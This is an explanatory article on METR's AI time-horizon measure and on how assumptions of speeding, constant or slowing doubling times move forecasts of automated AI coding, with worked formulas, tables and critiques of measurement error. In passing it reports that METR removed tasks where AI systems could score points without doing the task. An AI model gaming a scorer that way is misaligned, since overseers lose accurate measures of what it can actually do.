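# Superexponential or subexponential growth in AI time horizons: how forecasters weigh faster and slower doubling

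## Time horizons and the three growth shapes

The time horizon of an AI system is the length of the tasks it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%, where length means the working time a skilled person needs. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, introduced the measure in March 2025. The horizons of the best AI systems have doubled repeatedly since 2019, and forecasters extend that trend to estimate when AI will be able to do the programming behind AI research. Their dates depend heavily on whether future doublings will take the same time as past ones, less time, or more.

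Time horizons are measured in human working time because ordinary test scores do not carry over well from one generation of AI to the next. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), METR's paper on the method, points out that AI systems are reaching the top scores on individual benchmarks faster and faster. That leaves no common scale for comparing GPT-2, a text generator from 2019, with the systems of 2025 that write and debug programs. Human working time can be used for both because it ranges from seconds to hours.

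### How METR measures a horizon

METR starts with a collection of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with written instructions and an automatic scorer. The original collection had 170 tasks. The shortest take a person a few seconds, such as picking which of four file names belongs to a shell script. Finding and fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes. One eight-hour task is to get a thirtyfold speedup from a program that tests trading strategies.

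Skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, do the tasks while being timed. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 of these attempts, totaling 2,529 hours of work. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeeded, which gives a single slow attempt less weight than an ordinary average would. For two successes of one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. METR had no human times to use for 21 tasks, so its researchers estimated those lengths themselves.

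The AI system gets the same tasks, along with software that lets it run commands and use tools, and attempts each one about eight times. Every run counts as a pass or a failure. METR then fits a curve for that system, relating its chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. Slightly rearranged, the curve is

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where t is the length of a task and p is the chance that the system completes it. The other two numbers, h and β, are what METR adjusts until the curve matches the passes and failures as closely as it can. Statisticians call this a logistic curve. When t equals h the chance of success is exactly one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The steepness of the fall depends on β: each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by 2^β. The 80% horizon comes from the same curve, at the task length where it passes through 80%.

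Suppose an AI system attempts twenty tasks, five at each of four lengths, eight times each. It passes 33 of its 40 runs on ten-minute tasks, 26 of 40 on half-hour tasks, 14 of 40 on two-hour tasks and 7 of 40 on six-hour tasks. The best-fitting curve has a β of about 0.87. The 50% horizon is 60 minutes, where the curve crosses 50%, although no task in the set takes an hour. The 80% horizon is about 12 minutes. A gap of that size is normal, as Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

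The logistic formula is one way to estimate the horizon, but it is not part of the definition. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) defines a system's horizon at any success rate as the task length, measured by how long people take, at which its success curve falls to that rate. The curve can have any shape, provided that success always becomes less likely as tasks get longer. The paper's example is GPT-4, OpenAI's leading system of 2023, which has an estimated 50% horizon of four minutes, about as long as a person takes to look up a fact online.

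### What a horizon does not tell you

A two-hour time horizon refers to tasks that take a human two hours, not to how long an AI system can work unattended, as people often assume. METR uses the human's time as a proxy for a task's difficulty and ignores how long the AI takes. According to METR's measurements page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI systems are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

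A user cannot safely hand a system with a two-hour horizon every task that takes a person less than two hours. By definition, a system fails half the time on tasks at its 50% horizon, and its failures are not spread evenly across tasks. METR's page gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user who does not know in advance which group a task belongs to still has to check the work. In a January 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa, the paper's first author, wrote that some tasks are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, because mistakes in them are harmful or hard to spot. Kwa also warned that doubling the horizon does not double the degree of automation, since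 the remaining failures are likely to be more complicated and take more human labour to fix.

The tasks are also self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a program can score, and the people METR timed had no background knowledge of the project. Such knowledge makes people much faster. When Kwa and colleagues had contractors fix issues in METR's own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. A two-hour task in METR's sense is therefore closer to two hours for a new hire than to two hours for the engineer who wrote the system. Kwa's note also puts horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen and clicking at 40 to 100 times lower than those for software tasks.

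The definition of a single task matters once forecasts reach horizons of months and years. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could solve them in an hour. METR counts a task as long only if it is coherent work in which later steps depend on earlier ones, such as debugging a complicated system where each repair exposes a new fault.

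### The seven-month doubling

METR plots each system's horizon against its release date. The vertical axis is logarithmic, so equal distances represent equal multiplications, and the step from one minute to two is as tall as the step from one hour to two.

On that chart, the leading systems from 2019 to early 2025 lie close to a straight line. The 50% horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025. That is a 3,300-fold increase, or nearly twelve doublings, in about six years. METR's headline estimate in March 2025 was a doubling roughly every seven months. The version of the paper that includes o3 gives a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizon doubled at almost the same rate, every 204 days.

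Nguyen and Fithian note that release dates are not used to estimate the horizons, so the steady growth is an observation about AI systems rather than a product of the method. The slope is also more certain than any single horizon estimate. If METR's tasks happen to be easy for AI, they are easy for every system, which shifts the whole line upward but barely changes its slope.

The historical starting point is a doubling time of seven months, but recent growth has been faster. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months from METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

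### Exponential, superexponential and subexponential growth

The three shapes differ in what happens to the doubling time.

- **Exponential growth** has a constant doubling time. If the horizon takes six months to go from one hour to two, it takes six months to go from two to four, and six months again to go from 500 hours to 1,000. On a logarithmic axis this is a straight line.
- **Superexponential growth** has a shrinking doubling time. The first doubling might take six months, the next five and a half, the one after that five. The line bends upward.
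- **Subexponential growth** has a lengthening doubling time, say six months, then six and a half, then seven. The line bends downward, though the horizon keeps rising.

Here "exponential" means that the doubling time stays constant, though in everyday speech it often just means fast. A horizon that keeps doubling every three months is growing exponentially, however dramatic the results. A horizon whose doubling time fell from five years to four would be growing superexponentially, but slowly. Subexponential growth can look steady. If an AI system's horizon grew by exactly one hour every month, it would go from one hour to two in one month, from two to four in two months, and from four to eight in four months. It would gain hours at a constant rate, but each doubling would take twice as long as the one before.

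Growth can also speed up and remain exponential. If the doubling time drops once, from seven months to four, and then stays at four, the chart shows two straight lines on a log scale, joined at a corner. A forecaster who treats the corner as the start of a continuous upward bend will expect the doubling time to keep falling and will forecast much earlier dates.

### Why the shape matters so much to a forecast

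The best-known forecasts based on time horizons come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. The group forecasts when AI will reach two coding milestones. The first is the superhuman coder, which *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), the timing analysis behind the scenario, defines as an AI system that can do any coding task the leading company's best engineer does, thirty times as fast. The company must also be able to run thirty times as many copies of the system as it has human research engineers, using 5% of its computing budget. The group's later work uses the Automated Coder, which *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) describes as the point at which a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

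Lifland and Jurkovic started from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, the figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading system in early 2025. Jurkovic's central estimate of the horizon a superhuman coder needs was a month and a half of work, about ten doublings away. Lifland's was ten years of work, about sixteen doublings away, with an 80% range from one month to 1,200 years.

Over that many doublings a small change in each one adds up. Lifland and Jurkovic represented the three shapes by letting each doubling take the same time as the last, 10% less, or 10% more. The table applies those rules to a first doubling of seven months, METR's historical figure. (The forecast itself assumed a faster start, and it counted AI's help with research separately.)

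| Horizon reached from 15 minutes | Doublings | 10% less time each | Same time each | 10% more time each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 3 | 19 months | 21 months | 23 months |
| 256 hours, about a month and a half of work | 10 | 46 months | 70 months | 112 months |
| 16,384 hours, about eight years of work | 16 | 57 months | 112 months | 252 months |

After three doublings, the superexponential and subexponential cases are each only two months from the exponential one, a gap that measurement error can easily hide. After sixteen, the superexponential case has taken under five years and the subexponential case twenty-one. The latest doubling by then takes about six weeks in the superexponential case and almost two and a half years in the subexponential one.

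The growth shape also determines how much the other big uncertainty matters, which is how long a horizon the milestone requires. The six doublings between the table's last two rows, roughly the distance between Jurkovic's requirement and Lifland's, take 11 months if doublings shorten, three and a half years if they stay the same, and almost twelve years if they lengthen. A forecaster confident of superexponential growth can therefore be less precise about the requirement than one who expects growth to slow, for whom each extra doubling adds years to the date.

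The group's next, more elaborate model, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), has the same sensitivity, though it measures doublings against research progress instead of calendar time. The project's Daniel Kokotajlo reported that replacing the superexponential trend with an exponential one alone moved the forecast for the Automated Coder five years later, to 2034. In the note for METR, Kwa wrote that a single parameter, which sets how superexponential the growth is, can move the same model's forecast for the first Automated Coder anywhere between 2028 and 2050, and that there is little data to estimate it.

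## Writing the curves and turning them into dates

Lifland and Jurkovic stated their 10% rule for shortening and lengthening doublings only in words. Writing it as equations lets us check their dates by hand and makes some of the rule's consequences easier to see.

### The 10% rule as a formula

Let T be the time the first doubling takes, and d the fraction by which each doubling is shorter than the last, so that d = 0.1 in *AI 2027*. The first doubling takes T, the second T(1 − d), the third T(1 − d)^2, and so on. This is a geometric series, and its first n terms add up to

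time for n doublings = T (1 − (1 − d)^n) / d

If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the next two take 4.05 and 3.65 months, for a total of 12.2 months. The total grows with n but never reaches T/d, which is 45 months here.

titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, a long 2025 post by a computational physicist writing under that name, rearranged the sum to give the horizon at any time t. If n doublings have happened by then, (1 − d)^n equals 1 − t/t\*, where t\* stands for T/d. Taking logarithms gives n, and the horizon is the starting horizon h0 multiplied by 2^n. The result is

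h(t) = h0 (1 − t/t\*)^(−a), with a = ln 2 / −ln(1 − d)

For d = 0.1, the exponent a is about 6.6. As t approaches t\*, the bracket shrinks to zero and the horizon goes to infinity. The doubling time is proportional to the time left before t\*, so it falls linearly to zero. If d is tiny, t\* is far in the future and the formula is close to ordinary exponential growth, h0 × 2^(t/T).

For slowing growth the steps are the same. If each doubling takes a fraction g longer than the last,

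time for n doublings = T ((1 + g)^n − 1) / g

h(t) = h0 (1 + gt/T)^b, with b = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

For g = 0.1, the exponent b is about 7.3, and the horizon eventually grows in proportion to time raised to the power b. The doubling time increases linearly, and the curve has no end date and no ceiling.

### Three dates from one starting point

Lifland's central inputs, used here as an example, start with an 80% horizon of 15 minutes in March 2025 and a first doubling that takes 4.5 months. Lifland and Jurkovic chose 4.5 months by weighing METR's seven-month doubling time for 2019 to 2025 against faster recent trends of 3.5 and 2.5 months. The target is ten years of work, or 20,000 hours at 2,000 hours per work year. That is 80,000 times the starting horizon, and 2^16.3 is about 80,000, so the horizon has to double about 16.3 times.

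- **Speeding up.** 0.9^16.3 is about 0.18, so the doublings take 45 × 0.82, or 37 months. The date is April 2028.
- **Constant.** 16.3 doublings of 4.5 months take 73 months, which gives April 2031.
- **Slowing.** 1.1^16.3 is about 4.72, so the doublings take 45 × 3.72, or 168 months. The date is March 2039.

The dates are eleven years apart and the only difference in the inputs is the 10%.

The forecast itself did not stop here. It added about four months for making the system cheap and fast enough, subtracted about one because companies have better systems internally than they release, and then applied automation feedback. For the last step, let x be the share of the remaining progress already made, let m0 be the speed of software research now compared with its speed without AI help, and let m1 be the speed once superhuman coders exist. The intended formula was

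speed of software research = 1 + (m0 − 1) × ((m1 − 1) / (m0 − 1))^x

With m0 = 1.1 and m1 = 8.5, software research runs 1.87 times as fast at the halfway point. Software counts for half of overall progress, and AI does not speed up the other half, the growth in computing power, so the overall speed is the average of 1.87 and 1. The full formula shortens each of the three durations by 35%, from 37 months to 24, from 73 to 48 and from 168 to 109, giving March 2027, March 2029 and April 2034. A bug in the published code made the effect stronger than this. As titotal points out, this speedup makes the forecast's "exponential" case superexponential too.

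### Changing the inputs

The next table again leaves out automation feedback and changes one input at a time. The values for T are the ends of the forecasters' 80% range.

| Change from the example | Speeding up | Constant | Slowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | April 2028 | April 2031 | March 2039 |
| First doubling takes 2.5 months | December 2026 | August 2028 | December 2032 |
| First doubling takes 9 months | May 2031 | June 2037 | February 2053 |
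| Each doubling changes by 5% | June 2029 | April 2031 | April 2034 |
| Each doubling changes by 20% | January 2027 | April 2031 | November 2059 |
| Target of a month and a half of work | August 2027 | December 2028 | February 2031 |
| Target of 1,200 years of work | August 2028 | November 2033 | August 2055 |
| Starting horizon a thousand times shorter | September 2028 | January 2035 | March 2067 |

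Doubling T doubles all three durations, whatever the shape of the curve. A forecaster who expects the doubling time to shrink from nine months gets almost the same date as one who expects it to stay at 4.5 months.

The choice of target horizon hardly affects the forecast date if doublings speed up. Raising the target from ten years of work to 1,200 years, the top of Lifland's range, delays the date by four months on that curve, compared with two and a half years if the doubling time is constant and more than sixteen years if doublings slow down.

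The date depends heavily on the shrinkage d, which the original forecast set at exactly 10% in every simulation. titotal objected to this, and also found a graph on the *AI 2027* website whose caption said that each doubling gets 15% easier. In the example, a d of 15% would move the date from April 2028 to July 2027. Lifland's May 2025 update treated d as uncertain, which moved the median forecast by only a month. The uncertainty can still matter, because smaller and larger values of d move the date in opposite directions and can widen the range of dates without shifting its middle.

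Errors in measuring the starting horizon shift the forecast date much less than errors in the doubling time. Kwa and colleagues illustrate this by extrapolating from o1, an OpenAI system with a 39-minute horizon, to a horizon of one month, which takes 4.8 years at a constant 218 days per doubling. If the true starting horizon were half as long, the date would slip by 0.6 years, but if the doubling time were twice as long, it would slip by 4.8 years. On the speeding-up curve in the example above, halving the starting horizon matters even less, because it adds one doubling at the end, when doublings take about 25 days.

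### The finite-time singularity

A date at which a curve reaches infinity is called a finite-time singularity. In the example it falls 45 months after March 2025, in December 2028. The time to reach it is T/d, which doesn't depend on the starting horizon or the target. titotal thinks this makes the rule a strange choice of curve, because someone could start from a horizon of a nanosecond, set the target at a trillion years, and still forecast a superhuman coder before the end of 2029.

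An infinite horizon can be meaningful. Kwa and colleagues observe that if an AI system could do every task that human experts can, with a success rate of at least 80%, its 80% horizon would be infinite by definition, even if its capabilities were not. If anyone builds such a system, the horizon trend must have curved upward and reached infinity by its release date. But this argument places the singularity at the point when AI matches experts, whereas the 10% rule places it at T/d even if AI is still far from matching them.

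The last row of the table shows the problem. Starting from a horizon a thousand times shorter, just under a second, adds ten doublings. These would take almost four years at a constant 4.5 months each, but they add only five months on the speeding-up curve. titotal credits a Reddit user with running the original simulation from a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds. The most likely arrival date was still the middle of 2026, although the median moved to 2035. Lifland answered in the May 2025 update that anyone who greatly lowers the starting horizon should also lower the probability that growth is already superexponential there. That is reasonable, but it means that 10% per doubling was a judgement about horizons from roughly 15 minutes upward, not a general law of how horizons grow.

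The rule can also be applied backwards, so that each doubling takes longer than the one after it. The tenth doubling before March 2025 would then have taken 4.5 / 0.9^10 months, or about 13, and all ten together would have taken seven years. On METR's straight-line trend for the 80% horizon, at 204 days a doubling, ten doublings take five and a half years. The forecasters only applied the rule forwards, but titotal argues that 2025 isn't a special year, and that a curve meant to describe AI progress should also give sensible answers about 2022.

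Lifland's update let the bend start later. Growth stays exponential for m doublings before doubling times begin to shrink, which moves the singularity to mT + T/d. If the bend in the example starts after five doublings, at a horizon of eight hours, the ten-year target arrives in September 2029 instead of April 2028. The delay also fixes much of the problem with low starting points, because every doubling below eight hours now takes the full 4.5 months. But someone has to choose where the bend starts. When Hilton, in *Jacob Hilton's Shortform*, argued against giving superexponential fits much weight, one of the *AI 2027* forecasters replied that the delayed bend seemed "fairly ad hoc" and might not be kept in the next version.

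All of these formulas treat every doubling as an equal step, or assume that the steps change smoothly. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard METR's tasks are for AI directly from the AI systems' successes and failures, and found that difficulty barely rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. Above and below that range, it rises fairly steadily with each doubling. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A system improving at a steady pace would move quickly through the easy range and then appear to slow down. No smooth curve has that shape, and a forecaster who measured T in the easy range would set it too low.

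### The other curves in use

The 10% rule is one of many formulas for a trend that bends. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), a report by the research organisation Epoch AI, fitted eight curves to the logarithm of METR's horizons. The table gives their formulas, along with the two *AI 2027* rules and the logistic curve. Letters other than t are constants to estimate, and the same letter means different things in different rows.

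| Curve | ln h at time t | In the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | a + bt | Doubling time stays at ln 2 / b |
| Two lines with a breakpoint at s | a + bt before s, then a + bs + c(t − s) | Doubling time settles at ln 2 / c |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | Doubling time shrinks, more and more slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct^2 | Doubling time shrinks towards zero, horizon stays finite |
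| Power law, p above 1 | a + b(t + t0)^p | As for the quadratic, faster if p is above 2 |
| Exponential | a + b e^(ct) | Doubling time falls by a fixed percentage each year, horizon stays finite |
| *AI 2027*, speeding up | ln h0 − a ln(1 − t/t\*) | Infinite at t\* |
| Hyperbolic | a + b / (t0 − t) | Infinite at t0 |
| *AI 2027*, slowing | ln h0 + b ln(1 + gt/T) | Doubling time lengthens steadily, no ceiling |
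| Logistic | ln K − ln(1 + e^(−k(t − m))) | Horizon levels off at K |

Epoch AI's eighth curve is a variant of the second row. It fits one line to reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem step by step before answering, and another line to all other models, so the horizon can jump as well as change slope.

The names are confusing because some writers apply them to the horizon and others to its logarithm. Epoch AI uses "linear" for the trend METR calls exponential. Epoch AI's "exponential" curve is far steeper, a double exponential in the horizon itself. Kwa and colleagues tried and rejected a different "linear" curve, in which the horizon gains the same number of minutes every month, so its growth is subexponential.

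The exponential row and the 10% rule both take a fixed percentage off the doubling time, but the exponential row does so every year and the 10% rule after every doubling. Yearly cuts never bring the doubling time to zero. Under the 10% rule, each doubling is shorter than the last, so the cuts come faster and faster, and the doubling time reaches zero on a definite date.

Suppose four accelerating curves all start at 15 minutes in March 2025, with the growth rate and acceleration that the 10% rule gives at that moment. The *AI 2027* curve reaches ten years of work after 37 months, the hyperbolic after 42, the double exponential after 45 and the quadratic after 50. The choice of curve therefore moves the date by up to 13 months, about as much as changing d from 10% to 5%. The double exponential and the quadratic never reach infinity, yet they arrive only 8 and 13 months after the *AI 2027*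 curve, so the singularity is not the main reason for the early dates.

That comparison assumes agreement on how fast growth is accelerating today, which past data do not settle. titotal fitted the *AI 2027* curve and a quadratic, each with three adjustable parameters, to the same METR measurements and saw almost no difference in fit. The *AI 2027* curve goes to infinity before 2030, while the quadratic gives a horizon of a few months by then and ten years of work in mid-2031. A quadratic spreads its acceleration evenly over the whole record, whereas a curve that goes to infinity on a finite date accelerates mostly near the end. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a later statistical reanalysis, estimates that the horizon will reach 125 years between June 2031 and October 2033 on a straight line, and between July 2028 and March 2032 on a quadratic.

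Curves with a singularity are also very sensitive to their exponent. *Hyperbolic trend with upcoming singularity fits METR capabilities estimates*, a blog post from after GPT-5's release, used the same form as the speeding-up rule but tried whole-number exponents from 1 to 5 in place of 6.6. The fits put the singularity in November 2025, May 2026, November 2026, May 2027 and December 2027. The first three dates have passed, and horizons are still finite. The author withdrew the claim that the curve matched the data better than an exponential after a reader pointed out that the two fits used different scales.

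On a logistic curve, each doubling takes longer than the last, and the horizon levels off at a ceiling K. Long before its midpoint m, the curve is almost indistinguishable from an exponential, which is why Kwa and colleagues thought it essentially impossible to predict a plateau from data that show no sign of one. At the midpoint, or inflection point, the horizon is half of K, so after that it can never double again. titotal included a logistic curve with an admittedly arbitrary ceiling of ten hours among six illustrative forecasts, and on that curve the superhuman coder never arrives.

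*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted a logistic curve to METR's data up to November 2025 and put the inflection point at June 6, 2025. The best horizons were then around two hours, so the curve implied a ceiling of roughly four hours. Growth since then has ruled that curve out. By November 2026, Faisal was reporting on AI that could finish a week's worth of human work.

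Ge and colleagues' second model is harder to dismiss. It multiplies two logistic curves, one for the basic abilities of language models and one for the gains from reasoning training. The fitted inflection points were November 2024 for basic abilities and June 2026 for reasoning. They also prove a general result about such products. If k technologies have evenly spaced inflection points and the same early growth rate, their product grows exponentially at k times that rate before the first inflection point, because all of them contribute. Each time one technology matures, the growth rate drops by 1/k of its original value, so the curve bends downward in steps on a log scale. After the last inflection point, the product levels off.

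Under this model, the line on METR's chart stays straight only if new technologies keep replacing the ones that mature, and it flattens into a plateau if they stop. A forecaster can accept the model and still expect exponential growth, but has to say where the next technology will come from. The fitted dates don't account for any future technology, because the model is a product of two curves and has no term for a third.

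## Checking how far the measurements can be trusted

Fitting any of these curves assumes that METR's horizons are accurate, but the shape of the plot can depend on METR's methods as well as on AI progress. METR chooses the tasks, assigns each one a length, and picks the formula that turns passes and failures into a horizon. An error that affects every system equally barely changes the slope of the line, but one that affects recent systems more than old ones can make a straight line look bent or hide a real bend.

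### Three task sets and their doubling times

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that most of METR's original 170 tasks took people eight hours or less, so few of them could challenge the newest systems. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* introduced a revised set of 228 tasks. METR added 73 tasks and removed or changed 68 others, mostly because the instructions were confusing, the scorer had errors, or an AI system could score points without doing the task. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR then re-measured 14 of the 33 systems it had tested before.

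The table gives the doubling times for both sets, with METR's confidence intervals where it published them. No period includes systems released after November 2025.

| Period | Original tasks | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 197 days |
| From 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

METR did not rerun GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the new tasks, so the version 1.1 figure for the whole period relies on those models' old horizons.

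The start date changes the estimated doubling time more than the choice of tasks does. On the original tasks, starting in 2024 instead of 2019 cuts the doubling time from 196 days to 109, and switching to the new tasks cuts it by another 20. A blog post on the release, *METR Time Horizons*, compared the old headline doubling time of seven months with a new pace of tenfold growth a year. That pace is a doubling every 110 days, about the same as the original tasks gave from 2024 on, so the new tasks did not create the speed-up. They also don't independently confirm it, because 155 of the 228 tasks in the new set were carried over from the old one, some in revised form.

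The speed-up was much harder to see in the first version of METR's paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). As a check, that version left out the very short tasks and found that the growth rate from 2023 to 2025 was within 11% of the rate for 2019 to 2025.

Changing the tasks still shifted the recent trend noticeably for the same AI systems. The horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and that of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic system from November 2025, rose by 11%. Between the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and Opus 4.5, the horizon doubled 5.7 times on the old tasks and 6.5 times on the new ones. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. The new doubling time from 2023 on lies inside the old confidence interval, but METR warns against taking much comfort from that, because the interval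 allows for an entirely new set of tasks and the two sets overlap heavily.

METR also changed the software that runs the tests, but this mattered less. On the original tasks, o3's horizon fell from 94 minutes to 78 with the new software, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. METR found a statistically significant drop in scores for only two of the five systems it compared. It also ran three systems on the new tasks with both the old and new software, and each system's horizon was nearly the same either way.

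METR's choice of tasks could bias the trend in a way that adding more tasks would not fix. Kwa explains in a January 2026 note for METR that METR, like most benchmark developers, mainly builds tasks that AI cannot do yet but might manage in one or two years. Any task that a program can score can also be used for training, and AI companies train heavily on such tasks. If they have done more of this since 2024, scores on METR's tests may have pulled further ahead of performance on ordinary work, and some of the faster doubling would come from that widening gap.

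The November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues introduced METR's third task set, which includes more open-ended work and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the original ones. Faisal, citing the news site The Information, puts the horizon of recent systems such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about a work week and the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or 110 days. This doubling time is shorter than version 1.1's figure for growth from 2023 on and longer than its figure for growth from 2024 on. Faisal gives it as the current pace rather than as an average from a stated year, so on its own it does not show whether growth has sped up or slowed down since January.

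Press accounts make such comparisons harder. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the original plot's doubling time as four months, but METR's original headline figure was seven. Four months is roughly the version 1.1 figure from 2023 on. A doubling time of 3.6 months looks like a slight acceleration from four months, whereas growth looks almost twice as fast if the baseline is seven. Most of that larger difference comes from comparing a recent pace with a six-year average.

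The open-ended tasks cover work that a program cannot easily score. In one, AI systems designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the tests useful, Newsroom America reports. In another, the systems graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR rated newer systems such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, whereas systems a year earlier were clearly below it. But Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish. Forecasters' doubling times therefore describe tasks with checkable answers.

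### Running out of hard tasks

To locate the point where a system succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks on both sides of it. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, left few on the far side. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, counted 19 software engineering tasks in METR's set with estimated lengths of more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 completed 14 of them at least some of the time, and four of them reliably. (METR's figure of 31 covers all tasks of eight hours or more.)

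METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is more than twelve times the bottom, a difference of 3.6 doublings, or 13 months of progress at 3.6 months per doubling. The bottom equals the central estimate for Opus 4.5, which came out two and a half months earlier, so the measurement alone is compatible with anything from no improvement since Opus 4.5 to a twelvefold one.

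Kwa explained in a note for METR that error bars had historically been about a factor of two in each direction and were growing as systems approached the top of the test. Comparisons between systems are somewhat more precise because different systems' results on the tasks are correlated, but Kwa still saw little sense in asking whether a new system was 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best. Adding long tasks helps narrow the error bars. The upper end of Opus 4.5's interval was 4.4 times the central estimate on the original set and 2.3 times on version 1.1.

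When few tasks remain for estimating a horizon, the details of the analysis also matter more. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a mistake METR had made with regularisation, a penalty that discourages extreme values when fitting a curve. Fixing it lowered the 50% horizons of recent systems by up to 20%, and those of earlier systems by less.

A 20% cut is only a third of a doubling, or little more than a month of progress at the latest pace. But it affects the newest points, which matter most for detecting a change in the growth rate. Suppose the best horizon appears to double in four months, and then a correction takes 20% off the newest system and nothing off the older one. The horizon actually grew by 60%, so the doubling time over those months was 5.9 months. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* found that four differently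 shaped trends fit the version 1.1 data equally well, which is not surprising with this much uncertainty in the newest points.

### How long the long tasks take people

METR timed people on only five of the 31 tasks in version 1.1 that take eight hours or more. The lengths of the other 26 (84%) are estimates. Across all tasks, Nguyen and Fithian put the share without a usable human time at only 29%.

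Kwa's note credits Tom Cunningham, a colleague at METR, with noticing that METR could misjudge how much growth sped up in 2025 if it systematically overestimates or underestimates the length of long tasks. Older systems fail nearly all the long tasks, so their horizons depend mostly on shorter ones, which people have been timed doing. The newest systems' horizons depend on the long tasks.

In the version 1.1 figures, a factor-of-two error in METR's estimated times for long tasks could remove the acceleration or make it much stronger. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, has a horizon of 60 minutes, and Opus 4.5, from nine months later, has one of 320 minutes. That is 2.4 doublings, at 3.7 months each. If the estimates are twice the true lengths, and this doubles the later horizon but doesn't affect the earlier one, Opus 4.5's true horizon is 160 minutes and the doubling time is 6.4 months,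 almost exactly the long-run rate. If the estimates are instead half the true lengths, its horizon is 640 minutes and the doubling time is 2.6 months.

Over the whole record, the same error hardly matters. Time horizons doubled about 13 times between GPT-2 (two seconds) and Opus 4.5 (320 minutes), and taking one doubling away lengthens the average doubling time by 8%. Kwa makes a similar argument in the note for METR, saying that because the tasks span roughly a factor of 10,000 in length, even errors that grow with task length would not change the long-run doubling time much. This supports the six-year average, but forecasters who extend a faster recent trend rely on the part of the record that Cunningham's point puts in doubt.

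The most detailed check of the human times is *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), posted on the forum LessWrong at the end of November 2026. METR treats each task's length as exactly known, even though it often averages only a few attempts, leaves out the failed ones, and uses a rough estimate when nobody succeeded. ErnestScribbler calculated how the resulting uncertainty affects the horizons and, in turn, the doubling times.

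The doubling times moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons moved much more:

- Including the uncertainty in human times widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%.
- A systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person and another moved horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. For Opus 4.6, that would turn 12 hours into about five hours or about 28.
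- Taking failed attempts into account raised horizons by 28% to 47%.

Counting failed attempts would raise the horizons, because someone who gives up after six hours would have needed more than six to finish. METR left these attempts out because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's length. The horizons also depend on how the successful times are averaged. According to Kwa, the ordinary average would be about 25% higher than the geometric mean METR used.

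A factor of 2.3 is about 1.2 doublings. If it applies to every system, it does not change the doubling time, but at 3.6 months per doubling it shifts the forecast date of any given horizon by a little over four months.

ErnestScribbler names one bias that the check could not test. METR may have had stronger people attempt the harder tasks, and ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data. If stronger people did attempt them, the measured lengths of hard tasks are too short compared with those of easy ones, recent horizons are too low, and growth has been faster than the plot shows. Even when a doubling time is accurate to within 10% on average, forecasters may not be able to tell whether it is changing. To detect a change, they have to compare the slopes of two shorter periods, and each of those is less certain than the slope of the whole period.

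### The easy stretch between two and 30 minutes

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of task length adds the same amount of difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian dropped that assumption in an October 2026 reanalysis of 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, with results up to Claude Mythos in May 2026. Their simpler model is

log-odds of success = α − β f(log2 t)

where t is the human time, α is a system's ability, and β is the same for all systems. The function f converts human time into difficulty. In METR's formula f is a straight line. Here it is a spline, a flexible curve made of several smoothly joined pieces, with the one condition that difficulty never falls as tasks get longer.

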